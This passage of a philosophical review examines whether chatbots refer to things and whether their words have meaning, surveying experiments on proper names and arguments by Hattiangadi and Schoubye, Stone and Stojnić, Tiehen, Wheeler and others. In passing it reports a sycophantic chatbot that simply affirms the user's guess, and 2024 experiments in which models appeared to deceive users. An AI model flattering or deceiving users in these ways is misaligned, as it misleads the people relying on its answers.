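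The split within each group is more relevant to chatbots than the cultural difference, which attracted most of the attention. Even at Rutgers, only a narrow majority made the judgement that Kripke found obvious.

In *What is in a Name?*, Li, Liu and colleagues looked for the same split in children of about seven. In their story, a dog called Max wins the Super Dog Race and then leaves for the North Pole for good. Pickles comes second, but the announcer, who was asleep, tells the newspapers that Pickles won. Years later, a girl called Emily says that Pickles was the dog that won, which is all she knows about Pickles. Her statement is false if "Pickles" refers to the dog who had that name, and true if it refers to the dog who fits her description, Max.

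In the United States, 60% of the answers from 40 children and 65% of those from 47 adults were causal-historical. In China, the figures were 37% for 30 children and 48% for 47 adults. Because the children also differed, university courses cannot be the source of the difference. Politeness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Chinese participants rejected plainly false statements as readily as the Americans did. Li and colleagues suggest that Chinese participants may more easily take Emily's point of view, from which "Pickles" refers to the winner.

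Many participants gave one answer of each kind. Li and colleagues conclude that people in both countries have more than one way of working out what a name refers to and switch between them. If so, people can't be sorted into those who judge by description and those who judge by history.

### Whom John means and whom the name picks out

Critics of these experiments object that "talking about" is ambiguous. A participant might think the question is about what the name refers to (semantic reference) or about whom the speaker means (speaker reference). Someone who answers "Schmidt" may believe that the name refers to Gödel but think that John, who admires the discoverer of the theorem, has the discoverer in mind.

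Evidence suggests that participants read the question in different ways. Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood asked people who had answered it how they had understood it. Devitt and Porot (2018) report in *The Reference of Proper Names* that 44 out of 73 said it was about whom John thinks he is talking about. Sytsma and Livengood found only 39.4% causal-historical answers with the standard wording, but 73.8% when they made it clear that the question concerned the narrator's point of view.

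Domaneschi, Vignolo and Di Paola (2017), in *Testing the causal theory of reference*, avoided the phrase by asking people what they would do. They divided thirty Italian students at random into two groups. Students in the first group imagined being a detective whose employers want to find the painter of *The Woman on the Beach*, young Marco Salvi. The detective discovers that the real painter is old Eugenio Marini. The students showed whom they would look for by choosing a picture of the young man, a picture of the old man, or a covered box that stood for both or neither. In stories like this one, they chose the person with the name 58% of the time and the person who fitted the description 27%.

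The second group read the same stories with the added reason that the employers wanted the painter to produce a similar picture. This group chose the bearer of the name only 17% of the time and the person who fitted the description 67% of the time. The name's history was the same in both versions, so the detective's purpose must have made the difference. This does not show that the purpose changed what "Marco Salvi" refers to, because a detective who needs a painter will look for the painter, whatever his name is.

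Domaneschi and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in a second experiment, with 61 participants and names of both people and places. In one story, people in Sweden know the city of Yalmo as the site of the 99-day battle, but the battle took place on the nearby island of Grund. Participants said where they would go if someone asked them to go to "Yalmo, the place of the 99-days battle". They then imagined having made the trip and chose whether to say they had been to Yalmo or Grund.

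When the name belonged to a person, participants most often chose the bearer of the name and called him by it. For places, they most often chose the location that fitted the description, such as the island, and called it by its own name. Domaneschi and colleagues count both patterns in favour of the causal theory. They think the participants who chose the island understood what the person asking wanted, but still kept "Yalmo" as the name of the city. The place responses are weaker support than they appear, because the story had already called the island Grund. Even a participant who thought that "Yalmo" also referred to the island might have chosen "Grund" as the clearer name. The experiment does show that people can use a speaker's description to pick out a thing without accepting the speaker's name for it.

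### Using a name instead of judging it

Devitt and Porot object to asking people about reference at all. A person can use names competently without having reliable opinions about how names work, just as she can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. Devitt and Porot prefer to get people to use a name, and to infer from what those people say whom they take it to refer to.

One study recruited 256 people online and asked each of them one question about one story. In the main story, students in Hong Kong learn only that a man called Tsu Ch'ung Chih first determined the precise time of the solstices. In fact he stole the discovery from another astronomer. Some participants gave their opinion of Tsu Ch'ung Chih in their own words. The causal theory predicts that they would use the name for the thief and disapprove of him, rather than use it for the discoverer and praise him.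 Of the 20 answers, 19 fitted this prediction.

A defender of the description theory can reply that participants have learned from the story that Tsu Ch'ung Chih was a thief, and may now attach that description to his name. The description theory would then also predict disapproval. Devitt and Porot therefore asked a new group what they would say about him to someone from Hong Kong, where people know only the old description. Of the 19 answers they could classify, 17 still fitted the causal theory, although they discarded another eight as unclear.

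They also used a story of the Jonah type about Ambiorix, a leader of the ancient Gauls. In the story, his famous battles turn out to be legends. All 14 participants with usable answers responded as the causal theory predicts when asked what history books should now say about him. True-or-false questions about the two men mostly gave similar results, with 67% to 96% of answers against the description theory. In an earlier study in India, Mongolia and France, about a third of participants gave the answer that the description theory predicts to a question of this kind.

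These figures are much higher than those from Rutgers, but the groups were small and the wording had surprisingly large effects. Devitt and Porot also asked some participants directly whom the name "Tsu Ch'ung Chih" refers to, and 80% chose the thief, compared with only 53% in a pilot with almost the same text. After the pilot, they had slightly changed one sentence of the story and added a reminder to accept the story as true. They say they cannot explain the effect. Because the answers vary so much with small changes in wording, nobody can say with confidence what proportion of people judge by history.

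### Magnometers and board games

In the usual Gödel story, the narrator says that Gödel got hold of the manuscript. A participant who answers that John is talking about the man who got hold of it may be repeating the narrator without having considered what John's word refers to. In *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*, Toorman and Haukioja tested the stories themselves by replacing the names with words for tools and games. The causal theory seems not to apply to such words, because what kind of tool something is depends on the job people intend it to do, and which game something is depends on its rules.

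In one version, students in Hong Kong hear that an instrument called a "magnometer" measures magnetic fields. The instrument actually measures the spectrum of light and cannot measure magnetic fields, but no one notices. Participants judge whether it is true or false that magnometers can measure the spectrum of light. Answering "true" corresponds to answering that Tsu Ch'ung Chih was a thief, which is supposedly the causal-historical answer.

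Toorman and Haukioja recruited 1,193 British participants, excluded the 150 who failed an attention check, and gave each person one story. The table shows the percentage of supposedly causal-historical answers for the original names and for the tool and game words that replaced them.

| Story | Name | Tool word | Game word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel, from Machery and colleagues | 74 | 49 | 31 |
| Dog race, from Li and colleagues | 75 | 61 | 71 |
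| Ambiorix, where "false" is the causal answer | 71 | 82 | 76 |
| Ambiorix, where "true" is the causal answer | 86 | 96 | 79 |
| Tsu Ch'ung Chih, where "false" is the causal answer | 95 | 67 | 61 |
| Tsu Ch'ung Chih, where "true" is the causal answer | 84 | 69 | 83 |

Ten of the twelve tool and game versions produced a clear majority of supposedly causal answers. This may be because people treat tool words as Kripke treats "water", so that the word refers to whatever shares the inner structure of the original samples. Toorman and Haukioja tested this by describing a new instrument that measures magnetic fields equally well by a different physical method. Sixty percent of participants agreed that it was a magnometer, and between 78% and 98% gave the equivalent answer for four similar words. In another task, participants read that people had originally introduced a word for one kind of tool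 or game but now associate it with another. Between 64% and 96% used the current description to decide what the word referred to.

Toorman and Haukioja conclude that most or all of the answers in these experiments provide no evidence about whether the causal theory is true of names. They do not claim to know what causes the answers, and repeating the narrator is only one possible cause. Their figures leave some room for a milder conclusion. On the original Gödel story, the causal answer was 25 percentage points more common for the name than for the tool word, and 43 points more common than for the game word, so the type of word did affect answers to that story. But a causal-historical answer to one of these stories is poor evidence that the person was thinking about the name's history.

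### Water on another planet

Kripke and Evans both hold that causes determine reference, but disagree about which causes matter. *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference* (Koch and Wiegmann, 2022) tested this disagreement with a story about an uninhabited Twin Earth, where the liquid that looks like water is XYZ. In 1750, a group of people from Earth arrive there by teleportation. One of them, Mary, points to a pond and says that there is water in it. Nobody in the group knows any chemistry.

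Participants judged whether Mary's statement was true when she arrived and again when she repeated it forty years later. In one version, the settlers had spent those years drinking the liquid, bathing in it and calling it "water". In the other, they had slept the whole time. On Kripke's account, the word should keep its old reference in both versions, because no one intends to change it. Evans's account allows the reference to shift when the settlers are awake, as more and more of what they associate with "water" comes from XYZ.

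Before the experiment, Koch and Wiegmann trained participants to distinguish a true statement from one that the speaker has good reason to believe, and about a quarter failed the training. Among the 200 native English speakers in the final sample, only about 15% thought Mary's statement was true when she arrived. Mary was standing in front of the pond, but most participants did not think this direct contact with the liquid made her word "water" true of it.

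When the settlers had used the word every day for forty years, 32% of participants changed their answer from false to true. When the settlers had slept through those years, only 2% did. In a second experiment, which used the word "salt", the figures were 47% and 9%. Most participants did not report a change, but Evans did not claim that reference would change quickly, since the settlers would keep many memories of water on Earth. In a follow-up, 28% of those who still thought the statement about salt was false agreed that it would become true if people went on living there for much longer. Including these participants, Koch and Wiegmann calculate that 61% of answers conflict with Kripke's account.

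This is better evidence than the Gödel stories that people take causes into account, because the two versions differ in what the settlers did for forty years, while Mary's words and the pond stay the same. It also suggests that people consider more than a word's origin, since speakers' continued dealings with a new substance can change what people judge the word to refer to.

Participants answered differently when asked about reference instead of truth. When Mary had just arrived, more than 80% judged her statement false, yet about half said that her word "water" referred to XYZ or to both liquids, which should have made the statement true. Koch and Wiegmann attribute this to the training, which had covered only truth, so some participants answered the question about reference by saying what Mary meant to refer to. A survey question about what a chatbot "is referring to" would have the same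 problem, and the results could not show whether people were attributing reference to the words or to the system.

### When no link exists

A brief search turned up no experiment that varies whether a speaker or an AI system has had causal contact with an object and asks whether the speaker or system is talking or thinking about that object. Koch and Wiegmann come closest, but Mary can see the pond in both their versions. According to Toorman and Haukioja, every existing experiment on proper names follows the pattern of the Gödel or Jonah case. In both, the name has a real bearer, and a chain of uses connects the speaker to him.

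About 43% of the Rutgers answers to the Gödel stories were descriptive, taking John's "Gödel" to refer to Schmidt even though people had passed the name down from Gödel. These answers don't establish that people will credit a speaker with reference when no causal chain connects the speaker to the referent, because Schmidt wrote the proof that John later learned about in college. Someone who chose Schmidt might have been following the source of John's information, as Evans recommends, and not just matching a description to a man.

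In these experiments, many people seem to give weight to both description and causal history when they judge reference, and the balance depends on the question and on what they want to do with the answer. They might therefore credit a chatbot with reference if its description is fluent and accurate, even when the causal history is absent. This is a reasonable guess, but none of the studies tests it, and all of them concern human speakers.

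A simpler possibility is that readers of a chatbot's answer care a great deal about causal history but infer it from the description. Participants in these experiments have just read the whole history, whereas someone reading a chatbot's answer usually doesn't know it. Among people, an accurate account of an essay is good evidence that the speaker has read it or heard about it from someone who has, and readers may make the same inference about a chatbot.

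An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving all participants the same correct summary of *The Ferry Accounts*. Some would be told that the system had opened the file, some that it had seen only reviews, and some that it had produced the title and plot by chance. They would then answer two questions: whether the summary is true of the essay, and whether the system was talking about the essay. If participants in the chance group said yes to both, an accurate description would be enough for them to judge that the system was referring to the essay. If they said no to the second question, readers who ordinarily take chatbots to refer to things may be assuming that a causal link exists.

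## Communicative intention and whether words need it

A chatbot could have every causal link to *The Ferry Accounts* that a human reader has, and its sentences about the essay might still mean nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reach this conclusion about all text from language models, by an argument with two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and related attitudes.
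2. Large language models cannot have the right intentions and attitudes.
3. Therefore their outputs have no literal meaning.

The intentions they have in mind are mainly communicative. A communicative intention is a speaker's intention to get something across to an audience with words. The philosopher Paul Grice, who made the idea central to the theory of meaning in 1957, added that the speaker wants the audience to respond partly because they recognize this intention. A man who tells his wife that it is raining wants her to believe it, and wants part of her reason to be that he is telling her so.

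Bender and Koller's octopus argument also concludes that a machine lacks intentions, but it does so because the machine lacks causal contact with things. A system that has never encountered a coconut cannot intend to refer to one. The usual reply is that other speakers can supply the contact. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this for human speakers, but argue that contact is not enough, because a causal history that includes both the animal and the club does not determine which one a speaker means by "bat". Pointing a camera at a bat would give a language model contact with it, but would not by itself give the model an intention to use one word "bat" rather than the other.

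### Bats, glasses and boots

Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a speaker, Sita, who says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks she is looking at a flying mammal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they naturally take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, "bat" had the meaning she intended, even though the situation favoured the other meaning, which would have made her sentence true.

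If Sita could see that the object was one kind of bat or the other but not which, it would be odd for her to say outright that a bat was stuck in the window. But she might pass on a remark she had overheard by saying, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." The earlier speaker's intention then determines what she has reported, and she may not know what the speaker meant. This looks like the closest human parallel to a language model, but it depends on one earlier speaker having meant one thing, whereas a model has learned from a huge number of sentences that use one or the other of the two words spelled "bat".

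Pronouns raise the same difficulty. On reading "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," most readers will suppose that Maya was wearing the glasses. But if they know that Sita needs her red glasses to see far, they will suppose that Sita was. Given other background, they could suppose that Maya was wearing Sita's glasses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that only the speaker's intention can determine which reading is correct, so if a model without intentions produced the sentences, there would be no fact about whom "she" and "her" refer to.

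When Sita says "Malik is quite tall" about a five-year-old she babysits, her sentence needs a comparison. Malik is 130 cm tall. The average for boys his age is 102 to 109 cm, according to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who took the figure from ChatGPT. He is tall for his age but short for a human, and Sita's intention determines which comparison her sentence makes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow for an exception when a model's sentence takes its comparison from the user's prompt. This exception could be very large, since a chatbot nearly always writes in reply to someone. For example, a parent who asks about the height of a five-year-old has already supplied the comparison.

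These examples show at most that a speaker's intention determines which of a word's existing meanings applies. To extend the argument to every word, Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the sentence "There is something in the boot." In Canada a boot is footwear, but in Britain it can also be the luggage space of a car. Sounds and marks get their meanings from a community's conventions, and any string of letters could fall under countless different conventions. Something has to determine which conventions apply when someone uses a word, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think it is the speaker's intention, together with her beliefs about what the word means and how others will take it. She still can't mean whatever she likes. Among Canadians in Toronto, for example, Sita cannot use "boot" for part of a car, because she has no reason to think they will understand.

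Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply the point even to "and". On the theory that Piantadosi and Hill defend, a word like this could get its meaning from its role in reasoning. We can infer A from "A and B", and we can infer "A and B" from A and B taken separately. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can have the same structure, with an output that is on only when both inputs are on. They argue that this structure amounts to the meaning of "and" only if the things it joins already have meaning.

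Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not require conscious intentions, because small children can speak without thinking about conventions. Sita has two concepts, one for each kind of bat. If a belief containing the animal concept leads her to say the sentence, she has implicitly intended the word for the animal, whether or not she could explain this. Because this requirement is modest, the second premise, that models do not meet it, is a stronger claim.

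### What a model encodes

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise with facts about how models process text. A program first divides the text into tokens. One common method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges those that often occur together, so a token for English might be "ee" but probably not "aa". Many tokens are therefore neither words nor meaningful parts of words. Each token gets a number, and "bat" gets the same number whether it names an animal or sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the vector for "bat" cannot determine whether the model's output is about the animal or the equipment.

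This is true only of the first step. As Stone and Stojnić explain, the attention mechanism then computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word, using the text around it. At the start of training, the vectors for different occurrences of "racket" vary more or less at random. Training pushes the vectors for occurrences near "tennis" and "serve" in one direction, because this helps the network predict sports vocabulary. It pushes those for occurrences near "din" and "banging" in another, and the network ends up treating the two groups as different words. Dividing words into fragments is not obviously a problem either. People hear speech as a continuous stream, in which "I want a racket" can sound like "I want to rack it", so they also have to work out where the words are.

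Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a more general argument that this correction does not answer. Even if the vectors for the two kinds of bat differ, they are still lists of numbers, and numbers can stand for anything. The same type of network can learn from images, brain scans or proteins, and nothing in its calculations marks the numbers as words. But nothing in a nerve cell's signals marks what they are about either. If Sita's concept is still about bats, something else must make it so, and the obvious candidate is her history with bats and with English. Externalists and their critics were already arguing about whether a trained network has a suitable history, so the second premise is less independent of causal contact than it first appears.

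Hattiangadi and Schoubye also compare how Sita and a model would answer someone who asks how to get from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. Sita understands the names, remembers that the F train from Roosevelt Avenue goes to West 4th Street, and says so because she wants to help. A model, they argue, has no memories of Jackson Heights, only information about which tokens tend to occur together. It also chooses each token partly at random, so it can give incompatible answers to the same question at different times. Sita could also word her answer in different ways, but each would express the same belief. If a model's answers vary this way, it is reasonable to doubt that a stable intention lies behind them. But the claim that a model can have information only about tokens, because it was trained to predict them, comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription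 fallacy.

Stone and Stojnić also doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, for a different reason. Developers train chatbots to produce replies that score well with a reward model, a program that predicts which replies human raters will prefer. The reward model scores texts, not the propositions they express. Suppose a user asks which of two answers is right and adds that she thinks it is the first. A flattering system might reply "Yes, it's the first" when the first is right and "Yes, it's the second" when the second is. Its consistent preference is for the word "yes". The raters' general preferences are also poor evidence of what this particular user believes. Stone and Stojnić think that adding web searches or step-by-step reasoning makes communicative intentions even harder to find. Their argument shows that this kind of training does not guarantee such intentions, but a system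 might still have acquired them.

### Intentions about other minds

Tiehen argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) that models cannot have intentions about other people's mental states, the kind that Grice's account requires. The argument leaves open whether models have intentions of other kinds.

He starts from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes what one can expect after observing something from what one can expect after making it happen. Church records from Murcia, in Spain, cover the years 1600 to 1836. On days when the church there had held prayers for rain within the past month, rain was 71% more likely than on other days. The economists who studied the records think that long droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. In Pearl's notation, where "do" marks an intervention:

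P(rain | prayer) > P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain)

The frequencies alone fit both this explanation and the hypothesis that prayer causes rain. Pearl concludes that a system cannot learn what causes what if it learns only from such frequencies and has no built-in causal assumptions.

Tiehen then argues that understanding minds means understanding causes, for example that beliefs and desires together produce actions. So a system with no grasp of causes would have no concept of belief. Without that concept, it could not intend to give a reader a belief, or intend to do so by getting the reader to recognize its intention. In Tiehen's view, a church's chatbot in Murcia that wrote "Please God, make it rain" on all the right occasions would not be praying.

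The most direct objection is that models do well on tests of understanding minds. Tiehen cites research in which GPT-4 matched six-year-olds on stories about characters with false beliefs. In another study, it correctly answered 93% of questions about six layers of mental states (she knows that he believes that she wants, and so on), compared with 82% for people. He replies that a model can learn how the word "pain" goes with "crying" without any theory of what pain does, because the words are visible in text while other people's pains are hidden. He also expects that a system that understood minds would constantly lie, plead or make threats to get what it wants, and he saw little sign of this. He accepts that regular deception would be much better evidence against him than test scores, and says 2024 experiments by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, in which models appeared to deceive their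 users, may be relevant.

The evidence Tiehen discusses ends in 2024, so his claims about behaviour apply to the models of that time. His premise about causes also fits some newer systems poorly, because a system that learns partly by running code or editing files and then seeing the results gets information about what happens when it intervenes. Tiehen assumes Pearl's claim but acknowledges that other researchers dispute it.

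Even if Tiehen's argument succeeds, it does not support Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion. He grants that when a model produces "It is raining", the sentence has its conventional meaning, and denies only that the model means anything by it.

### Words that depart from what the speaker had in mind

Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true: chatbot output is meaningful, output is meaningful only if the chatbot has communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject the third. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, and argue that even people's words can be meaningful without communicative intentions.

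In psychological models of speech production, a speaker begins with a concept, which activates an entry in her mental lexicon, her store of known words. The activation spreads to related entries, and the most active one goes on to the stages that produce grammar and sound. Sometimes a related entry is the most active, and she says "tennis bat" instead of "tennis racket". An error at a later stage can turn "big feet" into "fig beet". The speaker who says "tennis bat" did not intend to say "bat", but the word still has its usual meaning.

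On this account, the word a person has used depends on which entry her speech system selected. A wave that leaves the letters of "Spain" in the sand has not selected a word. An entry belongs to a particular word because of its history. The "racket" used in tennis goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the "racket" that means noise began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound. A word carries its conventional meaning whenever someone produces it. A language model has learned from people's usage to distinguish the two words, and it draws on this distinction when it writes. Stone and Stojnić think this is enough for its output to consist of English words.

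They do not discuss Sita, but they would fairly clearly say that when she mistakes the sports equipment for an animal, her belief activates the entry for the animal, so her sentence is about an animal and is false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the same verdict, so the example doesn't favour either side. A slip of the tongue is more revealing. Suppose Sita knows that the thing in the window is a racket but says "bat" by mistake. Her concept of a racket led her to speak, so on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of implicit intentions it is hard to see why "bat" should have its usual meaning. Yet her listeners can fairly tell her that she used the wrong word.

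For a language model, the question is which of the two words its internal state corresponded to when it wrote "bat". If the preceding sentences mentioned wings and droppings, it was probably the word for the animal, and researchers could look for evidence of this inside the network. If the state did not clearly correspond to either word, the question may have no answer.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that slips happen to people who are trying to speak English to someone. A slip shows that one word can have a meaning the speaker didn't intend, but not that words could have meaning if the speaker had no intentions at all. Stone and Stojnić answer with a comparison to a chess program. Its output counts as a chess move because its programmers designed it to act in accordance with the rules, even though it does not intend to follow them. People need intentions to establish a convention,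 but on this view a system can produce sentences that fall under the convention without taking part in it. The two uses of "boot" would then be another case of selecting between words with different histories, and the model would not also have to intend to write British or Canadian English.

Pronouns need more explanation, because convention can't attach "she" to a single referent. Stone and Stojnić hold that rules of language rank the people mentioned so far by prominence, and that "she" refers to the most prominent female. The ranking depends partly on how the sentences are connected. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if Liz poked him because of the tickling, but Stanley if the tickling and the poking are being compared as two things that happened to Stanley.

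Against a defender of intentions, Stone and Stojnić argue that readers do more than work out whom the speaker had in mind. They use an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Thatcher is the only woman mentioned, so it should be easy to guess that the speaker means her. But people find the sentence wrong when it is read without stress on "her", as if the speaker had called Reagan "her". According to Stone and Stojnić, it still sounds wrong after the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher. They conclude that a rule makes an object pronoun in a comparison like this refer to the object of the previous clause.

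The sentences about the red glasses would then have at least two possible structures. If the second sentence explains how Sita managed to see so far, "she" refers to Sita. If it describes what Sita saw, "she" refers to Maya. Each structure determines the referent without anyone's intentions, but something must determine which structure the sentences have. For a human speaker, that would naturally be what the speaker was trying to explain or describe, which looks like a communicative intention again. For a chatbot, the earlier text or the model's processing would have to determine the structure. If neither did, the sentences would be ambiguous. This would be a much smaller concession than Hattiangadi and Schoubye want, since an ambiguous sentence has more than one meaning rather than none.

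Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, also defends meaning without communicative intentions, but he is more cautious about context. He uses J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, the act of uttering words as part of a vocabulary and a grammar. Someone who knows only that the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" consists of a noun and a verb can perform a phatic act by uttering it, and the sentence still means that the dog barks. Dust that settled into the shape of those words would mean nothing. Green argues that models are sensitive to grammar and therefore perform phatic acts, so their words keep their ordinary meaning. But in "The metal is not warm enough," how warm counts as enough depends on whether someone is keeping a plate of food warm or working iron. Green does not expect a model to settle such matters, and suggests that for many purposes its human readers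 can do so. On his view, the words in "Malik is quite tall" would be meaningful, but a reader might have to work out whom Malik is being compared with.

Stone and Stojnić call meaning a "low bar". They imagine three chatbots that produce the same conversation. One relies on hidden human writers, one uses simple rules to stitch together passages from existing texts, and one is a neural network. They argue that the sentences mean the same in all three cases and that developers gain nothing by judging them differently. If pronouns required intentions that chatbots lack, developers might replace ChatGPT's "because I never saw them" with "because I never saw specific references like Madonna or Instagram". The new wording would have been no better for Guinzburg. The example shows that the theory of intentions is a poor guide to improving chatbots, but someone who thinks both versions are meaningless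 could agree with that.

### The designers' purposes

Another option is to tie meaning to the purposes of the people who built the system. Samuel Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, imagines sharing an e-mail account with his son, also called Samuel. Both get automatic messages from Bank of America addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. Wheeler meant himself when he filled in the bank's form, and the bank's staff and programmers set up a system whose messages refer to its customers. Similarly, a thermostat that displays the correct temperature displays a truth, because its makers designed it to. Wheeler argues that ChatGPT's makers designed it to give true and relevant answers, and that its sentences are true when it succeeds. If an identical system arose by accident, its output would be neither true nor false.

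Wheeler rejects Koch's claim that a model inherits names through a chain of uses. In his view, training uses texts only as data about word sequences, much as someone might use philosophy books to count how often "and" occurs. Part of his evidence is ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is a weak basis for choosing between philosophical accounts of training. He suggests that ChatGPT treats names more or less as descriptions. This brings back the problem of Luke and Peano, because a model whose only description of Peano was false would not refer to Peano.

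Stone and Stojnić accept that designers' intentions can explain what form letters and automatic weather reports mean, but not what chatbot output means. A program that writes weather reports has data to put into words and rules for doing so. No designer decided that ChatGPT should write "those pieces" to Guinzburg, or what the phrase should refer to. Wheeler could answer that nobody at the bank was thinking of Samuel either, and that a general purpose is enough if the system fulfils it. But the bank has a record that connects each message to a customer, and a chatbot often has nothing comparable.

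A general purpose also explains some of Sita's examples better than others. Developers want a chatbot to reply in the user's language, so their intentions could make "boot" a word of British English in a reply to a British driver. But they have no intentions about what is stuck in Sita's window that could settle which meaning of "bat" is right. Their wish for true answers can't settle it either, because choosing whichever meaning makes a sentence true would turn many of a chatbot's mistakes into correct answers.

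### Human speakers as the standard

Cappelen and Dever think philosophers go wrong by building theories of meaning around human speakers and then asking whether machines satisfy them. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), they point out that if intentions determine what human utterances mean, and AI systems have none, then the meaning of AI output needs a different explanation, and they mention programmers' intentions as one possibility. They look instead for a more general theory that covers both humans and machines, such as their adaptation of Evans's dominant-source principle, an approach they began in *Making AI Intelligible*. They also consider whether some systems might need a theory unlike any that applies to people.

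Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a dominant source is not enough for reference, because most effects do not represent their causes. For a name in a model's output to refer to the source of some information, the model must have that information, and they have argued that it has information only about tokens. Their objection therefore depends on their account of what models encode.

Cappelen and Dever take a bolder approach in *Going Whole Hog*. They start from what they consider a plain observation, that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. Answering a question is an action, and actions involve intentions, so ChatGPT has intentions. Someone who shares Hattiangadi and Schoubye's doubts would argue in reverse that ChatGPT doesn't really answer questions, because it has no intentions. The better argument depends on whether one is more confident that ChatGPT answers questions or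 that it lacks intentions. Cappelen and Dever are far more confident that it answers questions. They say that hundreds of millions of people take ChatGPT to answer their questions, and that everyone knew people could use "Paris" to talk about Paris before anyone had a good theory of how.

The number of people who say that ChatGPT answers questions matters less than Cappelen and Dever suppose. If fluent text would lead people to say this whether or not it were true, a billion such reports are hardly better evidence than one. The comparison with "Paris" is more persuasive, since nobody should abandon an obvious fact because a theory can't accommodate it. But their opponents dispute whether it is an obvious fact that ChatGPT answers questions.

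Cappelen and Dever also explain how a model could come to have aims. A heart's purpose comes from evolution and a juicer's from its designer. They doubt that the designer model fits ChatGPT, because developers have so little control over the network that training produces, which is also a problem for Wheeler. They suggest that training creates aims much as evolution does, because settings that score well persist and others fade. On their account, the resulting system aims at truth because most of the people who wrote the training texts were trying to say true things. Even if they are right, aiming to produce true sentences is much less than having an intention that a particular reader is meant to recognize. Stone and Stojnić complain that Cappelen and Dever never explain what a communicative intention would be in a chatbot, or where exactly Grice went wrong.

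### Taking an answer as true

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Spain, reads "Madrid is the capital of Spain", and believes it. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, her belief is true and may even be knowledge, but she is mistaken if she thinks the output itself stated this truth. In their view, she supplied the meaning by reading the words as if a competent speaker had written them.

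Stone and Stojnić would say she is right to call the sentence true, and Green's account supports the same conclusion. Neither view implies that the chatbot told her anything. Tiehen can also accept that the sentence is true, but would say she is wrong if she thinks the chatbot asserted it. For Wheeler, the sentence is true in the way a thermostat's display is, because a system designed to produce truths has worked. Cappelen and Dever think she is right that the sentence is true and that the chatbot understood her question, knew the answer and told her.

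## Meaning supplied by the reader

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a chatbot's words mean nothing. If so, it is puzzling that nearly every reader finds meaning in them and that people learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers supply the meaning themselves.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt Putnam's ant example so that the ant's trail in the sand looks like the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." A reader, Sita, knows that an ant made the trail, but she still automatically reads it as English. She takes it to be about an animal or sports equipment, depending on which concept comes to mind. In effect, she pretends that a competent English speaker made the marks, though if pressed she would readily agree that the trail itself has no meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning that readers attribute through this kind of pretence "ersatz meaning".

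### An answer about flying mammals

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On the ersatz account, she gets from these words to a true belief as follows:

1. The answer contains the word "bat", and there is no fact about whether it stands for the animal or the sports equipment.
2. The user reads the answer as if a rational and cooperative speaker had written it. Such a speaker would have answered her question.
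3. She asked about mammals, so the answer is relevant only if "bat" stands for the animal.
4. This reading could also teach her something. The other reading would make the answer obviously false, since no cricket bat is a mammal.
5. She adopts the first reading and comes to believe, correctly, that bats are mammals that can fly.

Between people, clues like these usually lead the hearer to the meaning the speaker intended. A language model's answer has no intended meaning to find, so a user who took it to be about cricket bats would not have misunderstood it, but would have chosen an interpretation that was unlikely to inform her. Hattiangadi and Schoubye propose that, other things being equal, readers should choose the interpretation that gives them the best chance of gaining true beliefs or knowledge. Cappelen and Dever have used a similar principle to argue that the output of AI systems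 really has the meaning the principle selects, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't see what supports this stronger claim.

The question about mammals leaves little doubt about which reading of "bats" to choose. But if a user asks what people find in old attics and the answer includes "bats", both readings are relevant and either could be true. She would probably ask which kind, and if the chatbot replied "the animals", she would think she had learned what the first answer meant. On the ersatz account, she has only received more words to interpret, because the first answer had no meaning to clarify. This is a less natural description of the conversation, although someone who already believes that models lack intentions may accept it.

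Other philosophers think a model's text has derived meaning, which depends in the right way on texts that people made meaningful. In 2024, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compared language models to copying devices. A photocopy of *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about pesticides, is meaningful even though the photocopier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the photocopy is meaningful, because the machine preserves what Carson wrote. But a person who copied the book by hand and made enough mistakes would not preserve its meaning, and a photograph of the ant's trail would mean no more than the trail does.

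They also imagine a community whose language has the same word patterns as English but completely different meanings. A model trained on that community's writing would plausibly end up with the same weights, and produce the same output, as one trained on English. They conclude that a model responds to patterns that accompany meaning and not to meaning itself. But a photocopier would also produce the same marks whatever the original meant, and they accept that photocopies are meaningful. Their better argument against derived meaning is that a model usually recombines what people wrote instead of preserving it.

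### Meaning by courtesy

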